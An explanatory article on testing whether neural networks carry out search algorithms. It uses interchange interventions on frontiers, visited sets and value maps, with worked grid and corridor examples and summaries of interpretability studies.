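# Interchange interventions on the frontiers, visited sets and value maps of search algorithms

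## Search state, and what it means to swap it between two runs

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the same part recorded from a run on another input, and lets the first run continue. If the network carries out a known algorithm, and the replaced part holds one of the algorithm's variables, the altered run should produce the same output as the algorithm would with that variable replaced. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from the internals of neural networks, use this method to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The textbook examples involve variables with one simple value, such as a sum or a truth value. Search algorithms are harder to test because their variables are sets and arrays.

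### Searching a grid

The usual setting is a grid world, a rectangle of square cells with a start and a goal. An agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), every cell is open, a wall or the goal, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The task is to reach the goal, preferably by the shortest route.

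Breadth-first search finds that route by spreading outward from the start. It keeps two sets. The frontier, F, contains the cells that the search has found but not yet expanded, where expanding a cell means looking up its open neighbours. The visited set, V, contains the cells already found, which the search will not enter again. If N(F) stands for all open cells next to at least one cell of F, a single step of the search is

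F′ = N(F) \ V

V′ = V ∪ F′

The frontier and the visited set both begin with only the start node. Each step replaces the frontier with its unvisited neighbours and adds them to the visited set, until the frontier is empty. In *Graph Traversal on Tensor Cores*, Elbek and Kaya (2026) write the same update for arrays of zeros and ones with one entry per node, using a matrix multiplication to find the neighbours and a mask to remove the visited ones. In this form, the search state looks much like a layer of activations.

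Take a 3×3 grid with a wall in the middle. The top row is a, b, c; the middle row is d, wall, e; the bottom row is f, g, h. The search starts at a and the goal is h.

| Step | Frontier | Visited set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a |
| 1 | b, d | a, b, d |
| 2 | c, f | a, b, c, d, f |
| 3 | e, g | a, b, c, d, e, f, g |
| 4 | h | all eight open cells |

At step 2 the neighbours of b and d are a, c and f, but a is left out because the search has already visited it. The goal enters the frontier at step 4, so the shortest route takes four moves. This works in general because the frontier at step i is exactly the set of cells i moves from the start, as Demaine, Ku and Solomon show by induction in *Lecture 9* of their MIT algorithms course. Their version also records the neighbour from which the search reached each cell, and following those records back from the goal gives the route.

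Recording the step at which each cell entered the frontier produces a value map, an array that gives each cell a number, in this case its distance from the start. A search that begins at the goal would give the distance to the goal instead, which is more useful to an agent because it can move to whichever neighbour has the lowest number. In reinforcement learning, the number is usually the total reward an agent can expect from that cell onward, with later rewards discounted. The example grid in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, so without discounting, a cell d moves from the goal is worth 11 − d. As early as 1998, *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* described an attempt to train a neural network to produce a value map, taking a maze as an array and returning a number for every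 clear square. One square in its test maze had four equally good moves, so even a perfect value map does not always determine the agent's next move.

### What correct answers and readable activations leave open

Different algorithms can solve the same mazes. Dead-end filling, for example, repeatedly blocks off any cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the route remains. It never searches outward from the start.

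Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) that earlier researchers had trained on 9×9 mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze of the training type, up to 99×99 cells, as breadth-first search would. But the training mazes had no loops, and when Knutson and colleagues added loops, the network began to fail as dead-end filling does, by leaving the loops in its answer. Across 143,000 mazes, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. When they then let the start cell have more than one open neighbour, which both algorithms can handle, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. They concluded that the network had learned an approximation of dead-end filling. The results on these unusual mazes rule out breadth-first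 search but don't establish exactly what the network does instead.

An alternative is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to read a quantity from the network's activations. But even if a probe can recover the frontier at every step, the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this problem, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output layer gives them weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, even though that unit contributes nothing to the answer.

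This mistake is especially easy to make with search state. The frontier at step i is the set of cells at distance i from the start, so a probe may be able to recover it from any activations that encode those distances, whatever the network uses them for and even if it doesn't use them at all.

### Swapping one variable

To test whether the state is used, one has to change it and observe the effect. A causal model makes this precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations. Breadth-first search is also a causal model. Its variables are the frontier and the visited set at each step, and its mechanisms are the two lines of the update. Intervening on a variable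 means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value while leaving all other mechanisms unchanged.

An interchange intervention replaces a value in the run on one input, called the base input, with the corresponding value from the run on another, called the source input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, using a mapping that states which network activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables.

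The standard small example, from the 2021 paper, is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the network always answers correctly, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The mapping pairs S with a group of activations, L.

The algorithm returns 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6), where S is 4 + 5 = 9. Setting S to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then records L while the network processes (4, 5, 6), writes the recording over L during the run on (1, 2, 3), and lets the remaining layers finish. An output of 12 agrees with the hypothesis. An output of 6 means the swap made no difference, and 15 would suggest that L already holds the sum of all three numbers.

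A single success is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs is a poor test because each source number is 3 larger than its base counterpart. The output would also be 12 if L held x + z or y + z. With the base input (1, 3, 5) and the source input (4, 5, 6), which a tutorial by Stanford AI Lab uses, the output would be 14 if L held x + y, 13 if it held x + z and 12 if it held y + z. The 2021 paper requires agreement on all pairs. Three whole numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs. The network that gave the misleading probe result would fail quickly, since swapping its i + j unit never changes the output.

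Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of base and source pairs on which the altered network gives the same output as the altered algorithm. When the base and source inputs are always the same, this is ordinary accuracy. According to the Stanford tutorial, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still have less than perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

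The score can be above zero even if L plays no part in the addition network, because the altered output still counts as "right" whenever x + y is the same for both inputs, as it is for 6.7% of all pairs. In a maze the figure could be much higher, because many different frontiers lead to the same route. The choice of input pairs therefore matters a lot.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, swapped state partway through a sequence, which is closer to what a search requires. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even (its parity). Each network processed the beginning of a base string and, separately, the beginning of a source string. They then copied the activations of some hidden units from the source run into the base run and let the network continue on a shared ending. The swap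 succeeded if the network gave the correct answer for the source beginning followed by that ending. They tried every possible set of hidden units. All 30 networks had 100% accuracy without swaps, but the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore differ in how many units carry the parity, although this alone does not mean that they run different algorithms.

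### Causal abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, asks for more: altering the network and then reading off the algorithm's state must give the same result as altering the algorithm directly. If τ is the part of the mapping that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, the requirement is

τ(altered network's run) = altered algorithm's run

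for every intervention that the mapping covers. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat an equation of this form as the fundamental rule of abstraction, though they add that the field has reached no consensus on which of several related versions suits which situation.

Suppose a researcher replaces the frontier at step 2 of breadth-first search. They can overwrite the corresponding activations, run the network to step 4, and read off the frontier and visited set, or they can replace the frontier in the algorithm and apply the update twice. The requirement is that both procedures produce the same two sets. Comparing only the final routes is a much weaker check, because a network could return the right route every time even if its frontier was wrong in a part of the maze that the route never touches.

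Researchers can perform an interchange intervention without knowing in advance how the network encodes a frontier. They choose which activations to replace and take the new values from a source run, where the network itself produced them for a known frontier. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues point out that two inputs might produce identical activations in the chosen place even though the algorithm's variable differs between them. Those activations then can't be mapped to a single value of the variable, so the hypothesis fails even without a swap.

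*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, match in the same way. If we credit the child with a general algorithm for this, we should expect it to work for arrows too, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. Similarly, if a network passes every swap on loop-free mazes, this shows that it runs breadth-first search only on mazes of that kind. We would also need to test it on mazes with loops before claiming that it runs the general algorithm.

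### Edits and deletions

Two other operations look similar to interchange interventions in practice but support different conclusions. An edit sets internal state to a value the experimenter chose, instead of copying it from a source run. A common form is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations to influence its behaviour. If an experimenter writes a false goal into a maze network, the agent may well walk to it. But Geiger and colleagues explain that being able to control a network does not imply that an interchange analysis would succeed, although a successful analysis does imply control. An edit can push activations to values that no input would produce. It can even work through activations that are the same for every input, which cannot encode a frontier because swapping them between runs changes nothing.

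Deletion, or ablation, replaces activations with zeros, an average or noise. If a network stops solving mazes after someone deletes the supposed frontier, it depended on something in those activations. That could have been the frontier, the positions of the walls, or a signal that later layers need to work at all. In the words of the 2025 paper, ablation studies "do not characterize how that concept is used". An interchange intervention is more informative because the algorithm predicts a specific new answer for each pair of inputs, and a broken network is unlikely to give that answer.

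### When the variable is an array

Unlike the addition example, where S is one number and a single operation lies between the swap and the output, a search has a state with multiple parts and performs multiple operations after the swap.

The first decision is what to count as a variable. Bubble sort sorts a list by passing along it repeatedly and exchanging neighbours that are out of order. The 2025 paper's causal model of this algorithm has a separate variable for every list position on every pass, and the paper shows how to merge these into coarser variables. On a 5×5 grid, a frontier has 25 yes-or-no entries at each step, and the visited set has another 25. These entries can also be treated as separate variables or merged. A whole-array intervention replaces all the entries of an array at once, while a single-cell intervention changes only one.

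Single-cell interventions test the mapping in more detail, but they easily create an inconsistent state, a combination of values that no ordinary run of the algorithm produces. For instance, adding h to the frontier at step 1 of the 3×3 example gives a frontier of b, d and h. No breadth-first search from a single start could have that frontier on any grid, because if the cells are coloured like a chessboard, all cells at the same distance from the start have the same colour, and h differs from b and d. The update rule still determines what happens next. The next frontier is c, e, f and g, and the search enters h at step 3 instead of step 4. It is less clear whether a network would follow the rule here, since its training may not have included anything like this state.

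The example also shows that a changed cell alters its neighbours at the next step, and their neighbours at the step after. The change may spread, disappear when it reaches visited cells, or affect the final route only much later, so a comparison at a single step can miss it.

The base input continues to affect the run after the swap. In the maze network that Knutson and colleagues studied, every iteration receives the picture of the maze again, so some cells of a frontier copied from a source maze may lie inside the walls of the base maze. The network could also rebuild its state from the picture and undo the swap within a few iterations. Breadth-first search cannot do that, because it computes each new frontier only from the previous one, the visited set and the layout of the walls.

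## Swapping a frontier and a visited set on a small grid

Before trying a swap on a network, a researcher has to know what the algorithm would do after the same swap. A 5×5 grid with no walls is small enough to check by hand and still shows the main cases. Cells are written as (row, column), counted from the top left corner, so (1,4) is the fourth cell of the top row.

The base search starts at (1,1) and the source search at (5,5), the opposite corner. After two steps, each has a frontier of three cells and a visited set of six.

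| Run | Frontier after step 2 | Visited set after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | these three and (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) |
| Source | (3,5), (4,4), (5,3) | these three and (4,5), (5,4), (5,5) |

The answer is the step at which the goal enters the frontier, which equals the length of the shortest route. Every swap below takes place after step 2 in both runs, so the results don't depend on whether a network also keeps a separate count of steps.

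### Four interventions

Suppose the base goal is (1,4) and the source goal is (3,1). Without an intervention, the base answer is 3 and the source answer is 6. If we copy both the frontier and the visited set from the source run into the base run, the search continues outward from (5,5) until it reaches the base goal, which is five moves away, so the answer is 5.

Now suppose we copy only the frontier and leave the base run with its own visited set. The goal still enters at step 5. In the source run, the visited set stops the search from re-entering (4,5) and (5,4), which lie behind the frontier. The base's visited set doesn't contain these cells, so the search spreads back towards (5,5) as well as forwards, and step 3 adds six cells instead of four.

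| Step | Frontier without a swap | Both sets swapped | Frontier alone swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) | (2,5), (3,4), (4,3), (5,2) | the same four as with both sets, and (4,5), (5,4) |
| 4 | (1,5), (2,4), (3,3), (4,2), (5,1) | (1,5), (2,4), (3,3), (4,2), (5,1) | the same five, and (3,5), (4,4), (5,3), (5,5) |
| 5 | (2,5), (3,4), (4,3), (5,2) | (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) | (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) |

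At step 4 the search re-enters the three cells of the copied frontier because they were never in the base's visited set. By step 5 the two altered runs have the same frontier again, although one has visited all 25 cells and the other only 19.

With the goal at (1,4), the answer is 5 in both cases, and only the intermediate state differs. The two cases also give matching answers for any goal among the 13 cells that neither search had visited by step 2. A goal at (5,4), where the answer is 7 without a swap, would be more informative. The search enters that cell at step 3 if only the frontier is swapped, but never enters it if both sets are swapped, because the cell already counts as visited.

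Copying only the visited set has a similar effect. If the base goal is (4,4), six moves from (1,1), the frontier is still in the top left of the grid, but the goal is now in the visited set. The search therefore never enters it, and the frontier is empty at step 6. A network broken by the swap would probably fail to find a route too, so this case needs a control. If the goal is (4,3), which is not in the copied set, the search should still reach it at step 5, as it does without the swap.

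The remaining case copies only the entry for (4,4), which at step 2 is "yes" in the source's frontier and "no" in the base's. This gives the base run a frontier of four cells. If the goal is (5,5), the unaltered answer is 8. The copied cell leads to (4,5) and (5,4) at step 3 and to the goal at step 4, so the answer falls to 4.

### Choosing the base and source inputs

When both sets are swapped, the predicted answer is 5, which differs from both the base answer of 3 and the source answer of 6. If the prediction were 3, a network that ignored the swap would pass. A prediction of 6 would also be a problem, since a network could pass because the copied activations already contained the source's final answer. Many pairs fail to rule out these explanations. For example, every cell on the diagonal from (1,5) to (5,1) is four moves from both starts, so if the goal is there, the answer is 4 with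 or without the swap.

Researchers who study language models choose their pairs with the same problem in mind. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), the predicted output always differs from the model's output before the intervention. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) chose pairs for which three competing hypotheses predict answers that differ from each other and from the base answer. Their base input is a list, "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and a question about what Tim loves, so the base answer is tea. In the source input, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the copied activations hold the position of the relevant clause, the altered answer should be jam, which is second in the base list. If they hold the name in the question, it should be ale. If they hold a pointer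 to the answer itself, it should be pie.

Pie is also the source's answer, so the model could have reached it through a pointer or a copied answer. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new source inputs with an answer, such as cod, that did not appear in the base input. A copied answer would still produce cod, but a pointer would have no target. The model did not answer cod at the layer they were testing, but it did one layer later, which shows that it could output a word from outside the list.

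Another solution is to use several sources that have the same answer but different internal states. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They concluded that it first adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They then copied activations from these questions into ordinary addition problems. Sources with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, made the model output different numbers. The intervention never raised the probability of a month.

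Another source search starts at (5,1) with its goal at (3,5), and its answer is 6, the same as the previous source's. If we copy both of its sets into the base run, the search has to find a path from (5,1) to (1,4), so the answer is 7 instead of the 5 we got with the previous source. The base and source answers are 3 and 6 in both pairs, so no formula that uses only those two path lengths can get both predictions right. Matching pairs on path length, as researchers do with search depth in graphs, removes this kind of shortcut.

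When the whole state is swapped, the goal or the walls must differ between the two runs. Otherwise the altered base run is the same as the rest of the source run, and a network would pass the test whatever algorithm it used. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a similar result with GPT-2 small, a language model they fine-tuned to add three numbers. They tested what they call a trivial hypothesis, that a single variable holds the complete sum. It had perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every layer, even the early ones where other swaps showed that the model had not yet added anything.

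Open grids allow a further shortcut. The length of the shortest route between two cells is the difference in rows plus the difference in columns. A network could store only the start cell, receive (5,5) in the swap and calculate the distance to (1,4), which is 5. It would give the predicted answer without having a frontier.

Walls prevent this. Suppose the base grid has walls at (1,5) and (2,4), while the source grid stays open. The base and source answers are still 3 and 6, but after we swap both sets, the search can only reach (1,4) from (1,3), and it arrives at step 7. A network would answer 5 if it calculated the distance from the coordinates, or if the copied activations also carried the source's open grid. An answer of 6 would suggest that the activations carried the source's answer instead.

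How far a result generalises depends on the range of input pairs tested. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate parts of a computation inside language models, fixes the source input for every test case because the choice of source largely defines the task. Small inputs can also be misleading. Earlier studies used lists of two or three clauses and found that language models look up the answer by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 20 clauses and found that position explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour for the middle clauses.

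*PLOT* (2026) makes the general point that high interchange intervention accuracy supports a mapping only on the pairs evaluated. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives a way to find where a mapping holds. It represents each input as a node in a graph and joins two nodes if the interchange test succeeds for that pair. The mapping holds exactly within any group of inputs whose nodes are all joined to each other. For a maze network, the largest such group might be the mazes without loops.

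### One variable or 25

Swapping a whole frontier and swapping one of its cells test different hypotheses. The theory of causal abstraction relates these hypotheses through variable merging, which Geiger and colleagues define as replacing a group of variables with a single variable whose value is the combination of their values. Merging turns the 25 yes-or-no entries of a frontier into one variable. The mapping then covers only interventions that replace all 25 entries together. Changing only the entry for (4,4) has no counterpart in the merged algorithm, so the merged hypothesis makes no prediction about it.

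A network can pass every whole-array swap without having any part that represents an individual cell. Breadth-first search on an open 5×5 grid goes through at most 185 states, counting every step from every start. A network could give each state a code number and learn which code follows which. Copying the code from one run to another would transfer the frontier and the visited set perfectly, but no part of the code would represent the cell (4,4). The network also could not represent a frontier that appears in none of those states, whereas 25 separate binary entries allow 33,554,432 combinations.

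The inference is valid in the opposite direction because, as Geiger and colleagues note, exact abstractions can be chained. If the algorithm with 25 variables is an abstraction of the network, and the merged algorithm is an abstraction of that algorithm, then the merged algorithm is also an abstraction of the network. This inference requires the network to respond correctly when several cells change together, not only when they change one at a time.

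Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a gap of this kind in trained networks. Their networks read up to nine symbols and then repeated them in order, so the state between reading and repeating had to contain the whole list. To build a test, they chose a target output, such as b, d, a, c. The base input replaced some of these symbols, say the first and third, with random ones, and the source input replaced all the others. If the researchers had correctly located the first and third positions in the activations, copying those activations from the source run into the base run would make it output b, d, a, c.

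They tested this hypothesis about single positions against another in which the network stores overlapping pairs of neighbouring symbols.

| Hidden units | Swaps that succeeded, single positions | Swaps that succeeded, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

All of these networks repeated at least 97% of sequences correctly. A researcher who tested only the pairs in a 256-unit network would have found near-perfect agreement and could easily have assumed that the network also stored each position separately. The pairs overlap, so they are not strictly a merge, which would put each position in exactly one group. But the same logic applies, and Csordás and colleagues argue that success on single positions guarantees success on pairs. When testing pairs, they changed only one symbol at a time. Changing more would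 have replaced most of the state and made the test artificially easy, which is also a risk with whole-array swaps.

Geiger and colleagues' bubble sort model is only a partial precedent for arrays, because it merges variables across passes, so that each merged variable holds the full history of one list position. The histories of different positions must be consistent with one another, so the merged variables depend on each other cyclically. A whole-array intervention on a frontier instead merges all the cells at one step. This keeps the steps in order, so each frontier still depends only on what came before it.

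### States that no search produces

Copying both sets gives the base run a state that breadth-first search produces. The other three interventions create inconsistent states. In an ordinary run, every cell in the frontier is also in the visited set. After we copy the frontier alone, (3,5), (4,4) and (5,3) are in the frontier but not in the visited set. We could repair this by adding them to the visited set. Step 4 would then add six cells instead of nine, but the search would still spread back to (5,5).

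Whether a state is allowed also depends on how the researcher divides the algorithm into variables. Under the mapping Geiger and colleagues construct for interchange interventions, a variable may only take values it has on some input. If the frontier and the visited set are separate variables, each can come from a different run, and the combination doesn't have to occur in any single run. If they are merged into one variable, only combinations that occur together in some run are allowed.

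The single-cell case also depends on the choice of variables. If each cell is a variable, setting (4,4) to "yes" causes no problem, since the source run does so too. If the whole frontier is one variable, some run must produce a frontier of exactly (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) and (4,4). No run on an open 5×5 grid does, but a search from (3,3) does after two steps if there are walls at (2,4), (3,5), (4,2) and (5,3).

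Some researchers would consider an inconsistent state a harsher test. The update rule still applies to it, so a network that implements the rule should give the same result as the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses a definition of "strong" abstraction from earlier work that allows every intervention on the algorithm. This would include all the inconsistent combinations above.

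A well-known experiment with the board game Othello suggests that networks can sometimes meet this standard. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on sequences of moves and found that probes could read the position on the board from its activations. They then edited the activations, rather than performing an interchange intervention, until the probe reported a different state for one square, and checked which moves the model now predicted. On 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the altered model made an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The unaltered predictions would have produced 2.68. The altered model did at least as well on 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, which Li and colleagues included as a "stringent test", averaging 0.06 errors compared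 with 2.59 for the unaltered predictions.

Other researchers consider such tests unfair. Lorenz and Tull suggest that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set values that arise in the model. According to Pîslar and colleagues, the argument for interchange interventions is that the input and the algorithm fully determine what a copied state means. A state assembled from two runs has no single input that determines its meaning. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that causal interventions rely on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the network. They also note that activations outside their normal range can switch on pathways the network does not otherwise use.

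A right answer from a state the network could never have met is hard to explain by memorised runs. Failure is much less informative, because a network can search correctly without storing the frontier and the visited set separately. For example, it might store, for each cell, the step at which the search found it. This is enough for breadth-first search, because the cells with the current step number are the frontier and all the cells with any number are the visited set. But no one could change the frontier in this network and leave the visited set as it was, so the network would fail a test that swaps the frontier alone. Reports should therefore give accuracy on consistent and inconsistent states separately, and a failure only on inconsistent states shouldn't count against the claim that the network runs the algorithm.

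### Scoring the spread of a change

Interchange intervention accuracy ignores the steps between the swap and the answer, so a test of search state has to examine those steps too. Geiger and colleagues treat that accuracy as a special case of a more general measure, in which the researcher chooses how to compare the altered network with the altered algorithm, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the results. To measure spread, we can compare the state cell by cell at every step after the swap.

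It would be a mistake to count all the cells equally, because most of them are the same with or without the intervention. Let U be the algorithm's unaltered state at a given step, P the state it predicts after the intervention, and N the state decoded from the altered network. If D is the set of entries where P and U differ, then

score = (number of entries in D where N = P) / (number of entries in D)

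The score is 1 if the change has spread exactly as predicted and 0 if the network has continued as if there had been no intervention. The single-cell intervention adds (4,4) to the base frontier, which then develops as follows.

| Step | Cells in frontier, unaltered | Cells in frontier, predicted | Entries that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
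| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A network that ignored the intervention would agree with the prediction on 21 of the 25 cells at step 3 and on 24 at step 8, but it would score 0 at every step on the entries that the intervention changes. From step 5 onwards, every changed entry is a cell that should stay out of the frontier because the extra wave has already visited it. A network could therefore get steps 3 and 4 right and still fail later if it did not update its visited set.

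The score can be misleading on its own. At steps 3 and 4, all the entries that differ should be "yes", so a network that put every cell into the frontier would score 1. Researchers should therefore also count the cells that changed when they should not have. They should also score the visited set, because the frontier sometimes has no entries to score. When we copy both sets from the opposite corner, the two waves meet on the diagonal at step 4, and the frontier is identical to the unaltered one, but the visited sets differ in 20 cells.

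A swap needs only a description of which activations to replace. To score the spread, a researcher also needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's values, which *PLOT* distinguishes from that description, so that they can read off the frontier at each step.

Scoring should start immediately after the intervention, since the network may reverse it. In an example from the Othello experiment, the next layer restored the original colour of the edited square. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, which was reasonable because the board was supposed to stay fixed until the model predicted a move. In a search, the swap should be made only once, because writing the predicted frontier into the network at every step would make it impossible to test whether the network computes the next frontier itself.

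Even a change that spreads at the right speed may have nothing to do with search. Many networks that take a grid as a picture use 3×3 convolutions, layers that compute each cell's new activations from that cell and its eight neighbours. A change at one cell can then travel at most one cell per layer, whatever the network has learned. If a researcher altered the activations at (4,4), the difference would usually spread outward in a growing square, even in an untrained network. The square would reach the diagonal neighbour (5,5) after one layer, while the search needs two steps. But timing alone can't show whether the spread comes from search, because a trained network might use several layers for each step of the search.

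A better test checks whether walls block the spread of the search. The base grid has a single wall at (4,5), and the intervention copies the source's entry for (3,5) into the base frontier after step 2. The goal is (5,5), two cells below (3,5), with the wall between them. Without the intervention, the answer is 8. With it, the search has to go around the wall through (3,4), (4,4) and (5,4), so the answer should be 6. If the change passed straight through the wall, the goal would enter the frontier at step 4. The wall should never enter the frontier, which can be checked in the decoded state at every step.

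## Swapping a value map, and why the effect can fade

Breadth-first search builds each frontier from the previous one, so the effects of a swap usually keep spreading. Swapping a value map can have an effect that fades, because the standard algorithm for computing the map gradually corrects wrong entries. At each step, it recalculates every entry from the neighbouring entries and the rewards in the maze. A network that runs this algorithm perfectly will undo the swap, and a researcher who measures too late will find no effect.

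### Value iteration in a corridor

The algorithm is called value iteration. To update a cell, it considers every possible move, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the cell the move leads to, and keeps the best result:

V′(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s_a) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for making move a in cell s, s_a is the cell where the agent ends up, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. All cells update at once, using the old values. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general form that covers moves with uncertain results.

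A corridor has five cells, with the goal at cell 5. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, so the goal has a value of 0. No other move earns a reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent that bumps into the end wall stays where it is. Cell 4 is worth 1, cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, cell 2 is worth 0.81 and cell 1 is worth 0.729. Another update leaves these values unchanged, so the map has converged.

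Value iteration reaches this map from any starting values. The version in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) begins with random values. A swap partway through therefore only gives the algorithm a new starting point.

### Copying one value or all of them

In the source run, the goal is at cell 1 instead, and the settled values for cells 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. We can copy either just the source's value for cell 2 or all four values into the settled base map. In both cases, the reward for entering cell 5 stays in place.

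| Updates after the swap | Cells 1 to 4, only cell 2 copied | Cells 1 to 4, all four copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729, 1, 0.9, 1 | 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

When we copy only cell 2, its false value of 1 raises cell 1 to 0.9 at the first update, and cell 2 returns to 0.81. Cell 1 takes longer to recover because an agent there can bump into the wall and stay put, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the second update. Cell 3 never changes, since moving left to the false value is worth 0.9, the same as moving right.

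Replacing one cell of the value map and replacing every cell produce the same map after a single update, so the two swaps cannot be distinguished by reading the map after that.

The agent's moves recover sooner in some cells than in others. In the settled map, moving right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.729. The whole-array swap reverses these values, so immediately afterward the agent would turn left. One update later it would turn right again, although the map needs two more updates to recover fully. In cell 1 the effect comes later. The agent would still move right immediately after the swap, but one update later it would bump into the wall, because staying put is then worth 0.81 and moving right only 0.729. The two moves from cell 2 tie at that point, the two from cell 1 tie after the second update, and the best move from cell 4 never changes. If a network's agent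 kept turning left at cell 3, the copied activations would probably contain the source's goal or rewards as well as its values.

### How far a change travels and how long it lasts

Each new value depends only on the cells that one move can reach, so a change travels at most one cell per update. The change also shrinks. If the altered and unaltered maps differ by at most D in any cell, the value of any given move differs by at most γD between the two runs, because both have the same rewards. The value of the best move can't differ by more than the largest difference in any move's value, so the maps differ by at most γD after one update and γ^k D after k updates.

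In the single-cell example, the largest difference starts at 0.19, falls to 0.171 (exactly 0.9 × 0.19), then to 0.081, and then to 0. In a longer corridor, a change of 0.19 could not affect a cell 20 moves away until the twentieth update, and by then the effect would be at most 0.023.

With a single goal reward of 1 and swapped values between 0 and 1, the whole map is correct again after as many updates as there are moves from the farthest cell to the goal, which is four in the corridor. Values that are too low recover outward from the goal, one cell per update. Values that are too high shrink by at least a tenth at each update until they reach the correct level.

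Raising and lowering a value have different effects, because a cell's value depends only on its best move. A lowered value affects a neighbouring cell only if that cell's best move leads there and no other move is equally good. If we set cell 1 to 0, no other cell changes. Cell 4 lies on every route to the goal, so copying the source's 0.81 into it causes a dip that spreads along the whole corridor. Cell 3 falls to 0.729 at the first update, cell 2 to 0.6561 at the second, and cell 1 to 0.6561 at the third. Each returns to normal one update later. This prediction is very specific, but a researcher would have to decode the map to follow the dip, because it has little effect on the agent's moves. The two moves tie in cell 3 and then in cell 2. The best move changes only in cell 1, where the agent would bump into the wall if it chose its move just after the second update.

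### When to intervene and when to read

If a network runs value iteration, swapping its value map early in the computation should still lead to a normal final route, provided enough updates remain. But the route would also be normal if the network never used the swapped activations. To tell these cases apart, the researcher should let the map settle, make the swap, and then decode the map after every update, scoring the cells that should differ. If only the agent's moves are available, the researcher has to make the swap shortly before the network chooses a move, with the agent in a cell where the swap changes the predicted move.

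Experiments on a different task show how much the moment of reading can matter. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The models had to simulate a small machine over 32 inputs, giving its state and output after each one. The answer for position k first appeared at loop k.

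Zhou and colleagues copied the activations at position 8 and loop 8 from a run with different inputs up to that point. In each of ten models, the swap should have changed the rest of the run for 237 pairs. In all 237, every later answer matched what the machine would give from the copied state, as long as they read each position at the loop where its answer first appeared. By loop 32, the early answers had faded.

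Reading all the answers at the end would have missed an exact result. The answers also faded in runs without a swap, so the cause was different from the one in value iteration. Training had required only the last answer to be correct at the last loop.

### A distance rule that keeps old entries

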